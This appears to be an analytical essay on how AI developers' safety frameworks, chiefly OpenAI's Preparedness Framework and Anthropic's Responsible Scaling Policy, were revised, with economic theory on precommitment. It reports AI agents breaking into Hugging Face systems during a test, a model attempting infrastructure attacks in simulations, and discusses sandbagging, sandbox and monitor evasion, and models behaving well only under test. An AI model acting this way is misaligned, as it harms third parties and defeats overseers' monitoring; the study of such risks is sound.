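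Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no thresholds for persuasion. In the beta, a model counted as critical if it could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests, and OpenAI described such a model as a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states. By 2025 OpenAI had limited the framework to "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and decided that persuasion did not qualify. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and investigations of misuse.

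OpenAI argued that persuasion calls for a response from society as a whole. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was unconvinced and replied that this does not excuse the company from responding too. Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI was right to remove the persuasion category, though he was somewhat worried about models that manipulate or deceive. Mowshowitz seems right about the top of the old scale, because someone who could talk almost anyone into almost anything could plausibly get thousands of people killed. The case is much weaker for a model that writes good campaign leaflets, so OpenAI could have kept the category for extreme persuasion only.

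Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework introduced Research Categories for abilities that might cause severe harm but do not yet meet OpenAI's criteria for full tracking. The five categories are acting without direction over long periods, deliberately underperforming in tests ("sandbagging"), surviving and replicating independently, undermining safeguards, and helping with nuclear or radiological weapons. OpenAI promised to study these abilities and work out how to measure them. It listed possible responses but did not set High or Critical thresholds.

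Within the areas that OpenAI still tracks, several levels moved:

- **Cybersecurity.** A critical model in the beta could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". In version 2 it need only do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A model can reach this level sooner, so the rule became stricter.
- **Biology and chemistry.** The beta rated a model high if it enabled an expert to develop a novel threat. Version 2 covers novel threats only at the Critical level, and only highly dangerous ones.
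- **AI research.** A critical model in the beta could do AI research by itself, for example by finding and confirming a way to halve the computing power needed for a given result. Version 2 calls for a superhuman research agent, or for progress five times as fast as in 2024 that lasts several months. That is a far more demanding threshold.
- **Replication.** A model that could survive and copy itself in the wild was critical in the beta, so OpenAI could not have developed it further without mitigations. In version 2 this ability is a Research Category and halts nothing. Anthropic had made a similar change six months earlier, when it turned self-copying into a checkpoint.

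OpenAI's list of key changes includes the new categories but omits the redefinitions within the old ones. As with Anthropic's thresholds, a reader who looked only at the safeguards would miss these redefinitions.

### Misaligned models and fine-tuned ones

The largest addition in version 2 concerns harm that a model might do on its own inside OpenAI. Once a model has High cyber abilities, OpenAI must have safeguards against misalignment before using it internally on a large scale. According to the framework, such a model might be able to get around its sandbox or monitoring, which would leave OpenAI unable to track any other risk. The rules also cover major new agents that OpenAI never intends to sell.

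Stein-Perlman considered this much better than the beta's single sentence on alignment. He was less happy that only cyber abilities clearly triggered the requirement. A model that reaches High in AI self-improvement, and is therefore used in the company's research, needs only better security controls.

He also thought OpenAI would accept weak evidence. OpenAI can use "one or more" of five kinds of argument to show that a misaligned model could not cause harm, and some of these rely on how the model behaves in tests or how earlier models behaved in use. But a model hiding its aims could behave well whenever it might be under test and do something catastrophic only rarely. Good behaviour in a few thousand tests would not rule that out. His verdict, in the version of the critique on his website AI Lab Watch, was "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate".

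Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a narrow purpose. In the beta, OpenAI promised to test versions of its models fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse, to see the worst they could do. Version 2 still calls for testing a version that almost never refuses, but it makes fine-tuning depend on the access outsiders will have. OpenAI would do it, for example, before releasing a model's weights. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained publicly that the company had dropped the requirement without including this in its list of changes. The list does have an entry on how OpenAI gets the best performance out of a model under test, but it describes the new text as "more detail".

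The narrower test makes sense for a model available only through OpenAI's servers. It is less informative about a stolen model, which the thief could fine-tune for any purpose.

According to Stein-Perlman, however, OpenAI had ignored the promise to test fine-tuned versions while it was in force. He says the same of the beta's promise of independent audits, and calls the wording that replaced it "weaker but more honest". If he is right, some of the apparent loosening in April 2025 did not change what OpenAI did, because the company had already loosened its practice without publishing a revision.

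### Astra reaches the Critical level

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had Critical cyber abilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) dates this conclusion to the night before. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level.

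The evidence came from automated tests and expert assessments. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During this test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In the expert assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

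OpenAI began to release the model, as GPT-6 Astra, on September 3. At first only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI planned to admit more defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else faced refusals, classifiers and monitors that could stop a task. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that these safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including some unrelated to security.

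The 2023 beta might have allowed this, because it isn't obvious that Astra would have counted as critical under it. One way to reach that level was to find and exploit unknown flaws across all software projects, and success against a browser and an operating system doesn't establish that ability. The other was to devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a general goal, a condition that version 2 repeats word for word. When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, it described the model as able to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That meets version 2's wording on unknown flaws but falls short of the beta's "all software projects". The published results fit the beta's definition of a *high* model rather well, since that level covered valuable exploits developed against hardened targets without human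 help.

A high rating would have let OpenAI continue developing Astra but not deploy it until safeguards lowered the score to medium. In cybersecurity, medium meant roughly that a model made skilled attackers more than twice as fast at key tasks. The public version of Astra might have passed, because refusals and access limits counted as safeguards under the beta framework. But staff would have had to test it under the worst conditions they knew of. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past the refusals, and it is unclear how many of those the other safeguards would have caught.

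If OpenAI had rated Astra critical under the beta, it would have needed mitigations that lowered the score to high before making the model any more capable, and to medium before releasing it. It would also have needed dependable evidence that the model would not begin critical-level tasks unless told to. OpenAI has some evidence of this kind. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then simulated the hardest tasks from that test and gave its models opportunities to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 percent of the simulations, and Astra in none. This is a large improvement, though Stein-Perlman's objection to behavioural tests still applies.

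Version 2 looks stricter on paper. When a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The document has long appendices on the High standard but nothing comparable for Critical. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before OpenAI had updated it.

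It is harder to tell whether OpenAI broke the rule about halting. In August it paused the Astra work that did not yet meet its new security controls but continued some of the rest, so it did not halt fully. But by then it had concluded only that it could not rule out the Critical level. Anthropic's policy in 2025 required stronger safeguards when there was such doubt, whereas version 2 of OpenAI's framework has no general rule that doubt counts as reaching a threshold. The framework does require extra safeguards during development if OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical, and the company was adding them.

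By September 1, OpenAI had also said that safeguards for a model like Astra must robustly prevent malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in critical systems or attacking hardened targets, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes by itself. OpenAI could regard this as the missing standard. It is a weak standard, with no threshold for meeting either aim, but version 2 doesn't require the company to publish any standard.

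In one announcement, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. If the designation starts the halt, the halt began and ended on the same day. The beta would have given OpenAI less discretion, because its limits also applied to levels the company forecast a model would reach.

### The rewrite that OpenAI announced

On August 18, between the first warning about Astra and the formal designation, OpenAI announced that it would change the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) uses the word "evolve", while the press called the change a rewrite. The company said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current text. It cited the Hugging Face break-in, the early evidence about Astra, and rapid progress in its own research.

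The break-in exposed a gap in version 2. Most of its rules apply when OpenAI is about to deploy a model to customers or its own staff, and the tests are meant to inform that decision. At Hugging Face, the model caused damage while it was being tested. OpenAI acknowledged that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated it. Version 2 had identified escape from a sandbox as a danger 15 months earlier, but it required safeguards against misalignment only for large-scale internal deployment.

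OpenAI changed its practice before it changed its framework. It now requires monitoring in all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the cost of running monitored models. It also paused some training while it put the new controls in place.

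More announcements followed in the autumn:

- On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was "working on a framework to codify these practices".
- On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews that a model must pass to move from research to internal use and from there to the public. It added that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the results.
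- On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, put forward a starting point for safety standards that all developers would share.

None of these was a new version of the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI appears not to have published one by December 2026. In version 2, it had promised to review the framework at least once a year, but not to change it. When OpenAI issued a separate document on legal compliance in May 2026, it still called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach. OpenAI also kept using the framework's risk levels. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on November 5 the company released a second Critical model, built to find and exploit security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. The model's predecessor,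 GPT-5.6 Cyber, had been rated High.

So OpenAI has been operating under stricter rules than its framework contains. That is better than operating under looser ones, and a company that has just had an accident should improve its monitoring without waiting to update a document. But until the framework includes the stricter rules, outsiders would find it harder to notice if OpenAI relaxed them. A change to the framework has to go through OpenAI's formal review and leaves a new text that people can compare with the old one. OpenAI made no such promise about practices that it describes in blog posts.

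### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. It never promised a pause as firmly as Anthropic did. The 2024 version allowed it to adopt other protocols instead of putting a model on hold, and under the February 2025 version its response *may* involve a hold. That revision also added recommended security levels and an approach to deceptive models, so it did not simply weaken the framework. In September 2025 the company added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework. The two companies reached opposite conclusions about closely related risks, which suggests that the scientific evidence did not determine either decision.

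Meta's February 2025 framework was firmer. It called for Meta to stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold and not to release one that reached its high threshold. OpenAI drew on it for the criteria for choosing which abilities to track in version 2 of its own framework. xAI committed itself to much less, listing measures that it "may utilize".

METR's comparison of the twelve frameworks dates from December 2025, two months before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, so it cannot show whether other developers followed. OpenAI had not done so by December 2026. Its published framework still required it to halt development at the Critical level, but still did not specify the Critical standard.

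## Why keep a safety framework easy to revise?

Anthropic and OpenAI both call their frameworks living documents. The best argument for keeping them revisable is that decisions have to be made before anyone knows enough. This approach has precedents outside AI. In the 1970s, management scholars were already studying large companies that deliberately put off firm plans.

### Logical incrementalism

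James Brian Quinn, of Dartmouth College's business school, studied how ten large corporations made major changes of strategy. In *Managing strategies incrementally*, Quinn (1982) reported that executives made a series of partial decisions, relied a good deal on intuition, and gradually changed their shared view of what made sense as events unfolded. They rarely arrived at strategies by analysing their options, choosing goals and writing a long-range plan, which was the method the planning literature of the time recommended. Quinn had named the executives' gradual approach "logical incrementalism" in *Strategic change* (1978), and he presented the whole study in a book, *Strategies for change* (1980).

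Quinn called incrementalism logical because the managers he studied took small steps deliberately. *Managing Strategic Change* (1980) lists their reasons, several of which concern information. A small step shows how customers, competitors and regulators react before the company has committed much. The parts of a large decision also have different lead times, so a manager cannot sensibly settle them all at once. One of Quinn's cases was General Motors' decision to make its cars smaller. A carmaker making that change can pay for design studies and a prototype long before it commits a factory to the new cars.

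Quinn's other reasons for taking small steps were political. People resist a major change when managers hand it down fully formed, and they carry it out better if they helped shape it. Small steps give managers time to win them over. Quinn also warned against "premature momenta or closure". Once a company announces a firm goal, staff build budgets and careers around it, and the company may keep pursuing it after the original reasons no longer apply.

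The forerunner in public policy was the political scientist Charles Lindblom's 1959 essay "The Science of 'Muddling Through'". Lindblom argued that officials can't weigh every option against every value, so they compare a few policies that differ slightly from the current one and correct their mistakes at the next step. He also thought that almost every interest has some "watchdog" in government, and that decisions the watchdogs influence end up acceptable to everybody. The publisher's summary of *Managing Strategic Change* describes Quinn's approach as "a sort of purposeful 'muddling'". It differs from Lindblom's mainly in its purpose, since Quinn's executives were steering in a rough direction they had chosen.

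A study of ten large companies can't show that they did better than they would have with firm plans. Executives also like to describe their work as learning, and they may well remember repeated changes of mind that way.

### How well the theory fits a safety framework

Much of a safety framework consists of decisions that Quinn would have managers avoid making too early. In 2023, Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined because it did not know what models at that level would be like, which is a good reason to wait. Williams and Freund make a very similar argument, that the industry should not settle prematurely on one approach.

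A safety framework also needs support inside the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), has described what it took to make the company's models resist jailbreaks. Engineers had to build classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep their running costs low. Other staff handled complaints about false alarms, ruled on requests for exemptions, and made sure that partners selling the models on other platforms ran the same protections. Many of these people had other priorities, and they disagreed about how dangerous the models were. Karnofsky thinks the effort would probably have failed without something very much like the RSP. But a fairly firm public requirement brought these people together, which complicates the comparison with Quinn.

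The theory fits less well in three respects:

- Quinn's managers were keeping options open for themselves. If one of them put off a decision about a new product, no outsider could complain that he had broken his word. A developer that publishes a commitment to pause has told other people what to expect.
- Quinn set emergencies aside. He noted that crises occurred at some stage in almost all the strategies he investigated, but he was studying how managers handle change in the ordinary way. A pause commitment is meant for a moment that would feel like a crisis to everyone involved.
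- Small steps work when small mistakes show up early and can be put right. A developer that misjudges a catastrophic risk may get no mild warning first.

So Quinn's findings support easy revision of tests, thresholds and internal procedures much better than they support easy revision of the promise to stop.

### What Anthropic found when it checked its own compliance

Anthropic's 2023 policy contained unusually specific rules, and its first year is the best available evidence of what happens when a developer writes such rules early. In October 2024, Anthropic published a review of its own compliance that listed four shortfalls, all of which it judged to pose minimal risk. It concluded that it needed more flexible policies and a better process for tracking compliance. These lessons are very different, because a developer should change a bad rule, but changing a good rule that staff did not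 follow rewards the failure.

Anthropic said that missing its testing deadline by three days had let staff get better performance out of the model, and that its policy defined the interval between tests ambiguously. The delay is little cause for concern, but it supports a short grace period rather than the doubled interval Anthropic adopted. The better argument for doubling the interval was that short deadlines produce rushed tests. That may well be true, although hiring more testers would also have helped.

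Anthropic's policy named placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could work autonomously. The company used other tasks, which it considered a stronger test of whether a model could do work that takes an expert two to eight hours. On one reading, the policy required Anthropic to amend the text first, which it had not done. This was mostly a bad rule, since nobody benefits when a company runs a worse test because an old document names it. Still, using the policy's existing amendment procedure would have told outsiders about the switch at the time.

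Some of Anthropic's evaluations left out basic techniques for eliciting a model's best performance, such as best-of-N, in which the model answers several times and testers keep the best answer, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which they ask it to reason step by step. The rule on elicitation was good, because a low score is reassuring only if testers tried hard to get a high one, but Anthropic complied with it poorly. Anthropic said that it had disclosed the gaps in its internal Capability Report, thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models, and would now track such gaps systematically. In the same revision, however, it replaced its numerical requirement for elicitation with a general one.

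Anthropic promised a sixfold safety buffer, but its techniques could not measure the buffer with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. The promise was a bad rule because even diligent staff could not have complied with it.

However, a developer that discovers it can't measure its margin is less safe than it thought, and the obvious response is to test more often or apply safeguards sooner. In the same revision, Anthropic instead lengthened the calendar interval between tests. It argued that the risk was small while abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, and that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

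By this count, two of the four shortfalls involved a rule that needed changing, one involved staff failing to follow a sound rule, and the late tests involved a little of both. The evidence supports both of Anthropic's lessons, but not loosening every rule that caused trouble. The review was possible only because the rules were specific. If the policy had called for tests "at regular intervals", no one could have identified a test as three days late, and the public would have learned less about how the policy was working.

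### When a threshold is too expensive to cross

Burdensome rules can also distort the assessments that trigger them. Anthropic had reason not to declare a higher threshold crossed, because that could have meant a pause. Williams and Freund note that this incentive could have misled the public about the risk.

Karnofsky has described the same problem from inside the company. Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could have greatly damaged Anthropic while, in his view, doing the public little good. He does not believe the company made any unreasonable decisions, but he says he felt pressure to conclude that its models lacked the dangerous abilities and that its safeguards were on track.

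This can happen without anyone lying. Dangerous-capability tests usually leave the staff uncertain, so somebody must decide how much suspicion is enough to declare that a model has crossed the threshold. Suppose the company would lose 10 units, through an accident or a scandal, if it failed to declare a model that had crossed, and that declaring would lose it only 1 unit because the safeguards are ready. A company that minimises its expected losses will declare once it thinks the probability of a crossing is above 10 percent. If declaring would lose it 8 units, it will wait until the probability is above 80 percent, even with the same test results. If the loss from declaring is more than 10 units, it will never declare. Real staff don't calculate like this, but they will look harder for flaws in a test whose result would halt the company. In a note to *Managing Strategic Change*, Quinn cites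 a similar finding from research on businesses by Cyert, Dill and March, that existing policies may unconsciously bias the information managers get in favour of views they already value.

The record fits this argument reasonably well. Anthropic's May 2025 policy allowed it to release a model that had crossed a threshold once the model had the ASL-3 safeguards and a follow-up assessment had confirmed that it needed nothing stronger. Those safeguards were nearly ready, and Anthropic applied them to Claude Opus 4 because it suspected, but had not confirmed, that the model needed them. In November 2026, when it no longer had a commitment to pause, Anthropic announced that it had met its AI research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and declared the safeguards sufficient for release in the same announcement, so the designation did not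 delay the model either.

These cases are weak evidence, because other things were changing too. By November 2026 the models were much more capable, and Anthropic made its announcement in a stock market filing, where a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors. Concealment had therefore become riskier, even if candour had also become easier.

The argument also applies to almost any rule with serious consequences. A restaurant that must close if it finds rats has a reason not to look for them. Cities usually keep the rule and send an independent inspector. Removing the consequence will probably make a developer's reports more honest, but those reports were supposed to lead to stronger safeguards. The perverse incentive is therefore a good reason to change either the consequence or who decides whether it applies, and Anthropic has mostly changed the consequence.

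### Karnofsky's case against binding rules written early

Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea of these policies and wrote the Carnegie Endowment primer on if-then commitments. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, with the RSP as his main responsibility. He has an interest in defending the revision, but he knows better than most how the old policy worked in practice. Some of what he reports is unflattering to the company and to his own earlier judgment.

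Karnofsky's central argument is that a rigid commitment relies on its writers' predictions about what will matter. The commitment makes it harder for the company to do the wrong thing later if those predictions are correct, but harder to do the right thing if they are wrong. The less confident the writers are, the less rigid the commitment should be. Karnofsky now thinks good binding rules are harder to write than he once believed.

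Karnofsky also thinks that a bad rule does more harm than people expect. The staff who care most about safety do much of the compliance work, so a bad rule wastes the time of the people whose time is most valuable. Those who find a rule unreasonable will follow its letter and ignore its purpose. And if safety rules repeatedly impose large burdens for small benefits, other employees and the public may turn against the whole project. Karnofsky therefore wants as much risk reduction as possible for a given amount of commercial harm, because he thinks this achieves more in the end than demanding the strictest possible commitment.

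His evidence comes from three targets that the old policy set for Anthropic:

- **Resistance to jailbreaks.** This was ambitious but turned out to be achievable, and the company achieved a good deal. Karnofsky is nevertheless unsure that it was worth all the effort.
- **ASL-3 security.** The requirement led Anthropic to build up its security work faster. But much of the effort went into protecting model weights, especially by limiting how fast data could leave the company's systems. He worries that Anthropic neglected many duller improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.
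- **ASL-4 security.** Staff generally understood this to mean protecting the weights against states. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of needing it within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to get there in time without a pause or something that amounted to one. Staff could gamble on long shots or make ordinary improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. The urgency that had driven the ASL-3 work disappeared.

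He concludes that public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable, and compares them to a runner who does better over five kilometres when aiming for a personal best than for a world record. This is a convincing account of motivation, and the early results of Anthropic's Roadmap are consistent with it. It is less convincing as an account of limits, which should depend on how dangerous a model is rather than on what the company can achieve. If a model is too dangerous to have without security against attacks by states, it remains so when the company can't provide that security.

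Karnofsky also says that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had expected people to treat later loosening as dishonourable. Critics who punish every retreat may therefore lead developers to promise very little. That matters if a promise is meant to prompt useful work, because an ambitious requirement can do this, as ASL-3 did, even if it lasts only until it becomes painful. But someone who has planned around the requirement would be better off with a modest one that lasts.

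Karnofsky wants it to be hard to replace good policies for bad reasons, but he objects to making every change hard regardless of the reason. He gives a small example of the friction he likes. After Anthropic published its report on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, staff considering a change to the classifiers often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the next update. The report did not prevent any particular change, but it made people more hesitant about changes that increased risk.

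### Telling learning from relaxation

To apply Karnofsky's standard, an outsider needs some way to recognise a bad reason. Most of the case for flexibility is that developers learn. A developer writes a rule when it knows little, then finds that the danger is different from what it supposed, or that a test doesn't measure what it was meant to. Keeping such a rule would help nobody. Anthropic's placeholder tasks are an easy example.

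Sometimes, though, the developer learns only that a rule is expensive. That can be a good reason to drop an ordinary internal rule. A safety commitment is different because the developer agreed in advance to bear a cost. In 2023, for example, Anthropic said it would manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. If the company then has to bear the cost it promised to accept, it hasn't learned anything new about whether the promise was wise.

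One test of whether a revision reflects learning is whether the developer would still have made it if complying with the old rule had been no burden. If not, the revision is a relaxation. A relaxation can still be the right decision, but the developer should defend it as one, by explaining what protection it is giving up and why reducing the burden is worth that loss.

If a developer revises its rules only because it has learned more, then over many revisions it should tighten them about as often as it loosens them, because its early guesses should turn out too lax about as often as too strict. This is a rough guide, since a cautious developer might deliberately start with strict rules and relax them as it learns more.

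In a footnote of May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic excluded more insiders from the ASL-3 security standard. Its stated reasons were all about risk, but it would have had little reason to exclude those insiders then if it could easily have stopped them. Karnofsky's account supports this. He says that some staff thought the standard required protection even against technically sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights, and that this would have been unrealistic in the time available. Others had understood the standard to be lower all along. The amendment therefore settled a disagreement, but in favour of the standard that the company could meet. Anthropic may be right about the risk from insiders, but the change still looks like a relaxation.

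Version 3.0, in which Anthropic dropped the pause commitment and turned SL4 security into a recommendation, is harder to classify. The change was partly based on what Anthropic had learned. In 2023, the company had hoped that by the time it needed the most demanding safeguards, the world would clearly see the dangers and governments would help. That prediction was wrong. Anthropic also learned that it could not tell clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, so a pause would have been less persuasive as a warning than it had expected.

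But neither lesson leads naturally to the changes Anthropic made. A developer that can't tell whether its model has crossed a threshold can act on suspicion, as Anthropic did in May 2025, or write a clearer threshold. And if SL4 security had imposed no burden, Anthropic would have adopted it rather than merely recommending it. Karnofsky says that the revision was mainly about correcting design flaws and that the poor prospects for regulation were not recent news. Yet the flaw he describes in the ASL-4 requirement is the burden it imposed, since one company could not meet it without falling far behind.

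Anthropic would reply that the test defines learning about risk too narrowly. If a pause would hand the lead to less careful companies, complying would itself put the public at risk, so learning that competitors won't stop counts as learning about risk. Williams and Freund agree that the collective action problem is real. If the reply is correct, version 3.0 passes the test. But the reply depends on a forecast of what would happen if Anthropic paused, and Anthropic conceded when it published the policy that that situation had not yet arisen. Acting on the forecast would also serve both the company's commercial interest and its view of the public good, so outsiders have reason to ask for better evidence than they would need for a change to a biology test.

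## Why might a safety commitment need to be hard to revise?

Being free to revise its safety policy can hurt a developer when other people make decisions based on what they expect it to do later. If they know it can easily change its mind, they may not trust it in the first place, even if it would never have misused that freedom. Much of the case for flexibility overlooks this because it assumes that a developer loses nothing by being free to revise its policy, since it can always leave a good rule alone.

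### Gaining by giving up options

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out much of the theory of precommitment during the Cold War. The United States had promised to defend distant allies, but it wasn't obvious that it would go to war for them. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) recounts how Schelling used game theory to propose that a state can make its commitments more credible by tying its own hands. For example, an army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, and an enemy who knows this has to plan accordingly.

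That is a threat, whereas a pause commitment is a promise, but Schelling's reasoning covers both. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he imagined a kidnapper who wants to free his victim but fears that the victim will inform on him. The victim will gladly promise silence, but both men know that he will have no reason to keep the promise once he is free. Schelling's remedy was for the victim to confess to a shameful act, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, so that the kidnapper could blackmail him later. The victim would then have a reason to stay silent, so the kidnapper could let him go.

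Schelling noticed that companies benefit in a similar way from the law that lets people sue them, because few people would lend money to a company they couldn't sue.

The victim in this story may be sincere, but the kidnapper must act first and can't know what the victim will do afterward. People who rely on a developer's promise to pause are in much the same position as the kidnapper, because they must decide whether to trust the developer long before it has to choose whether to pause.

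### Why the best plan changes

Economists call it time inconsistency when the best plan to announce today is no longer the best one to follow when the time comes. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) is the classic account, and one of its examples is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody built houses there, and people would stay away if they believed it would never build flood defences. But once the houses are standing, the government's best choice is to protect them. People foresee this and build, and the army's engineers then put up the dams and levees.

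Patents raise the same problem. Once someone has invented a drug, society benefits most if every manufacturer can copy it, but if a government allowed this, people would soon invent fewer drugs.

Kydland and Prescott also gave the argument in general form. They compared two ways to choose a policy for a later period. A planner with discretion waits until the period arrives and picks whatever is best then, taking people's earlier decisions as fixed. But those decisions depended on what people expected the later policy to be. Compared with the best overall plan, the planner's calculation leaves out one term, which is the product of two effects:

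(effect of the later policy on people's earlier decisions) × (effect of those decisions on welfare)

Being free to revise a rule does no harm if nobody's decisions depend on that rule. This is a reason to treat the parts of a safety framework differently. Hardly anyone outside Anthropic made plans that depended on which placeholder tasks it used to test for autonomy, so the company lost little by being free to change them. But anyone who takes a job or shelves a bill because of a pause commitment is relying on what the company will do later.

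Kydland and Prescott wrote that policymakers need not be "stupid or evil" for discretion to fail. They need not be short-sighted either, and discretion would still fail if they knew exactly what their actions would do. Karnofsky's case against binding rules, by contrast, rests on what developers don't yet know. Both arguments can be right, because a developer may have reason to revise a rule as it learns more even when other people need to rely on that rule staying fixed.

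Economic policy is an imperfect guide where the two reasons conflict. Kydland and Prescott thought that steady policies, such as constant tax rates, were safer when economists understood the economy poorly. A constant tax rate is a fairly cautious choice, but in 2023 it was much less clear which fixed rules for testing AI models would prove cautious and which would merely waste effort.

They recommended simple rules, so that everyone notices when a policymaker breaks one, and institutions that make the rules slow and hard to change except in emergencies. For example, Congress might pass rules for taxes and the money supply that take effect only after two years. By contrast, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allows the company to publish a revision on the day it takes effect.

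A rule of this kind can prescribe different responses to different circumstances. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes such conditional rules from rules that ignore circumstances, such as a flat refusal of flood relief. Either kind restrains policymakers as long as they settle the responses in advance. An if-then commitment is a conditional rule, and it could include a carefully written exception.

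### When a promise to pause is credible

Suppose a developer promises to pause if its model reaches a capability threshold before the safeguards are ready. Being believed is worth 8 units to the developer, because good engineers join, customers trust it and governments give it more freedom. When the model reaches the threshold, going ahead is worth 5 units more than pausing, so the developer is tempted to break its promise. If it does, it loses *c* units.

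| | No promise | Promise, *c* = 2 | Promise, *c* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from being believed | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Choice at the threshold | Proceeds, +5 | Proceeds, +5 | Pauses, 0 |
| Cost of breaking the promise | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 8 |

If *c* is 2, the developer gains a net 3 by proceeding, so it will proceed. Observers can work this out beforehand, so they don't believe the promise, and the developer doesn't get the 8 units. It ends up with 3, less than the 5 it would have had by promising nothing.

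If *c* is 6, proceeding would leave the developer 1 unit worse off than pausing, so it will pause. Observers can work this out too, and the developer ends up with 8. It is better off because breaking its promise would lose it 6 units, and it never incurs that loss because it pauses.

In general, the promise is credible only if the developer would lose more by breaking it (*c*) than it would gain. The 8 units don't affect the decision at the threshold because the developer has already received them. If the developer will need people's trust again, *c* includes the future trust it would lose. That may be most of *c* for a voluntary promise that no court can enforce.

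Second, a self-interested developer will want to make a credible promise only if being believed is worth more to it than the tempting option it gives up, as it is here (8 versus 5).

A developer can also escape a promise by revising it. If the developer can amend its policy by the proper procedure, it will choose whichever of breach or revision carries the smaller penalty. Suppose that the penalty would be 6 for an open breach but 2 for an orderly revision, with a changelog and a blog post explaining the change. The developer will revise, observers will foresee the revision, and the result is the same as if *c* had been 2 all along. People who want a pause commitment to be credible care so much about the amendment procedure because a heavy penalty for breaking a rule does little if the rule is easy to change.

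Observers also have to notice when a developer breaches or quietly weakens a commitment. If they have only an even chance of noticing, a penalty of 6 averages out to 3, which is less than the temptation. Vague wording and redefined thresholds can therefore make a commitment less credible even if the developer never changes the sentence that promises a pause.

These numbers are a simplification. In practice, outsiders don't know *c* or the size of the temptation, and they usually only partly believe a promise. A developer whose founders would resign rather than break a promise may be trusted no more than one whose founders wouldn't, so it has to find some way to show the difference.

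### Which costs make a promise believable?

Political scientists have studied this problem mostly in diplomacy, where a government that would fight and one that is bluffing can make the same threat. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to show that they mean it. They can sink costs by doing something expensive in advance, such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands by making a commitment that they will be punished for breaking, typically by voters at home.

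Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, describes the distinction as one between signalling and commitment, which scholars had often confused and which are easy to confuse in AI as well. If the invented developer spends 3 units on a safety laboratory, observers learn something about its character, because a cynical developer might not have done so. But the 3 units are gone whatever it does next, so at the threshold it still compares a temptation of 5 with the same *c*, a comparison that only tying its hands would change.

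Spending on safeguards is a special case because it can also reduce the temptation to break a commitment. If the safeguards are nearly finished when a model reaches the threshold that requires them, the pause will be short and the developer will gain little by skipping it. Anthropic's early work on ASL-3 left the company with much less to gain from breaking its promise in May 2025, although it didn't make the consequences of breaking it any worse.

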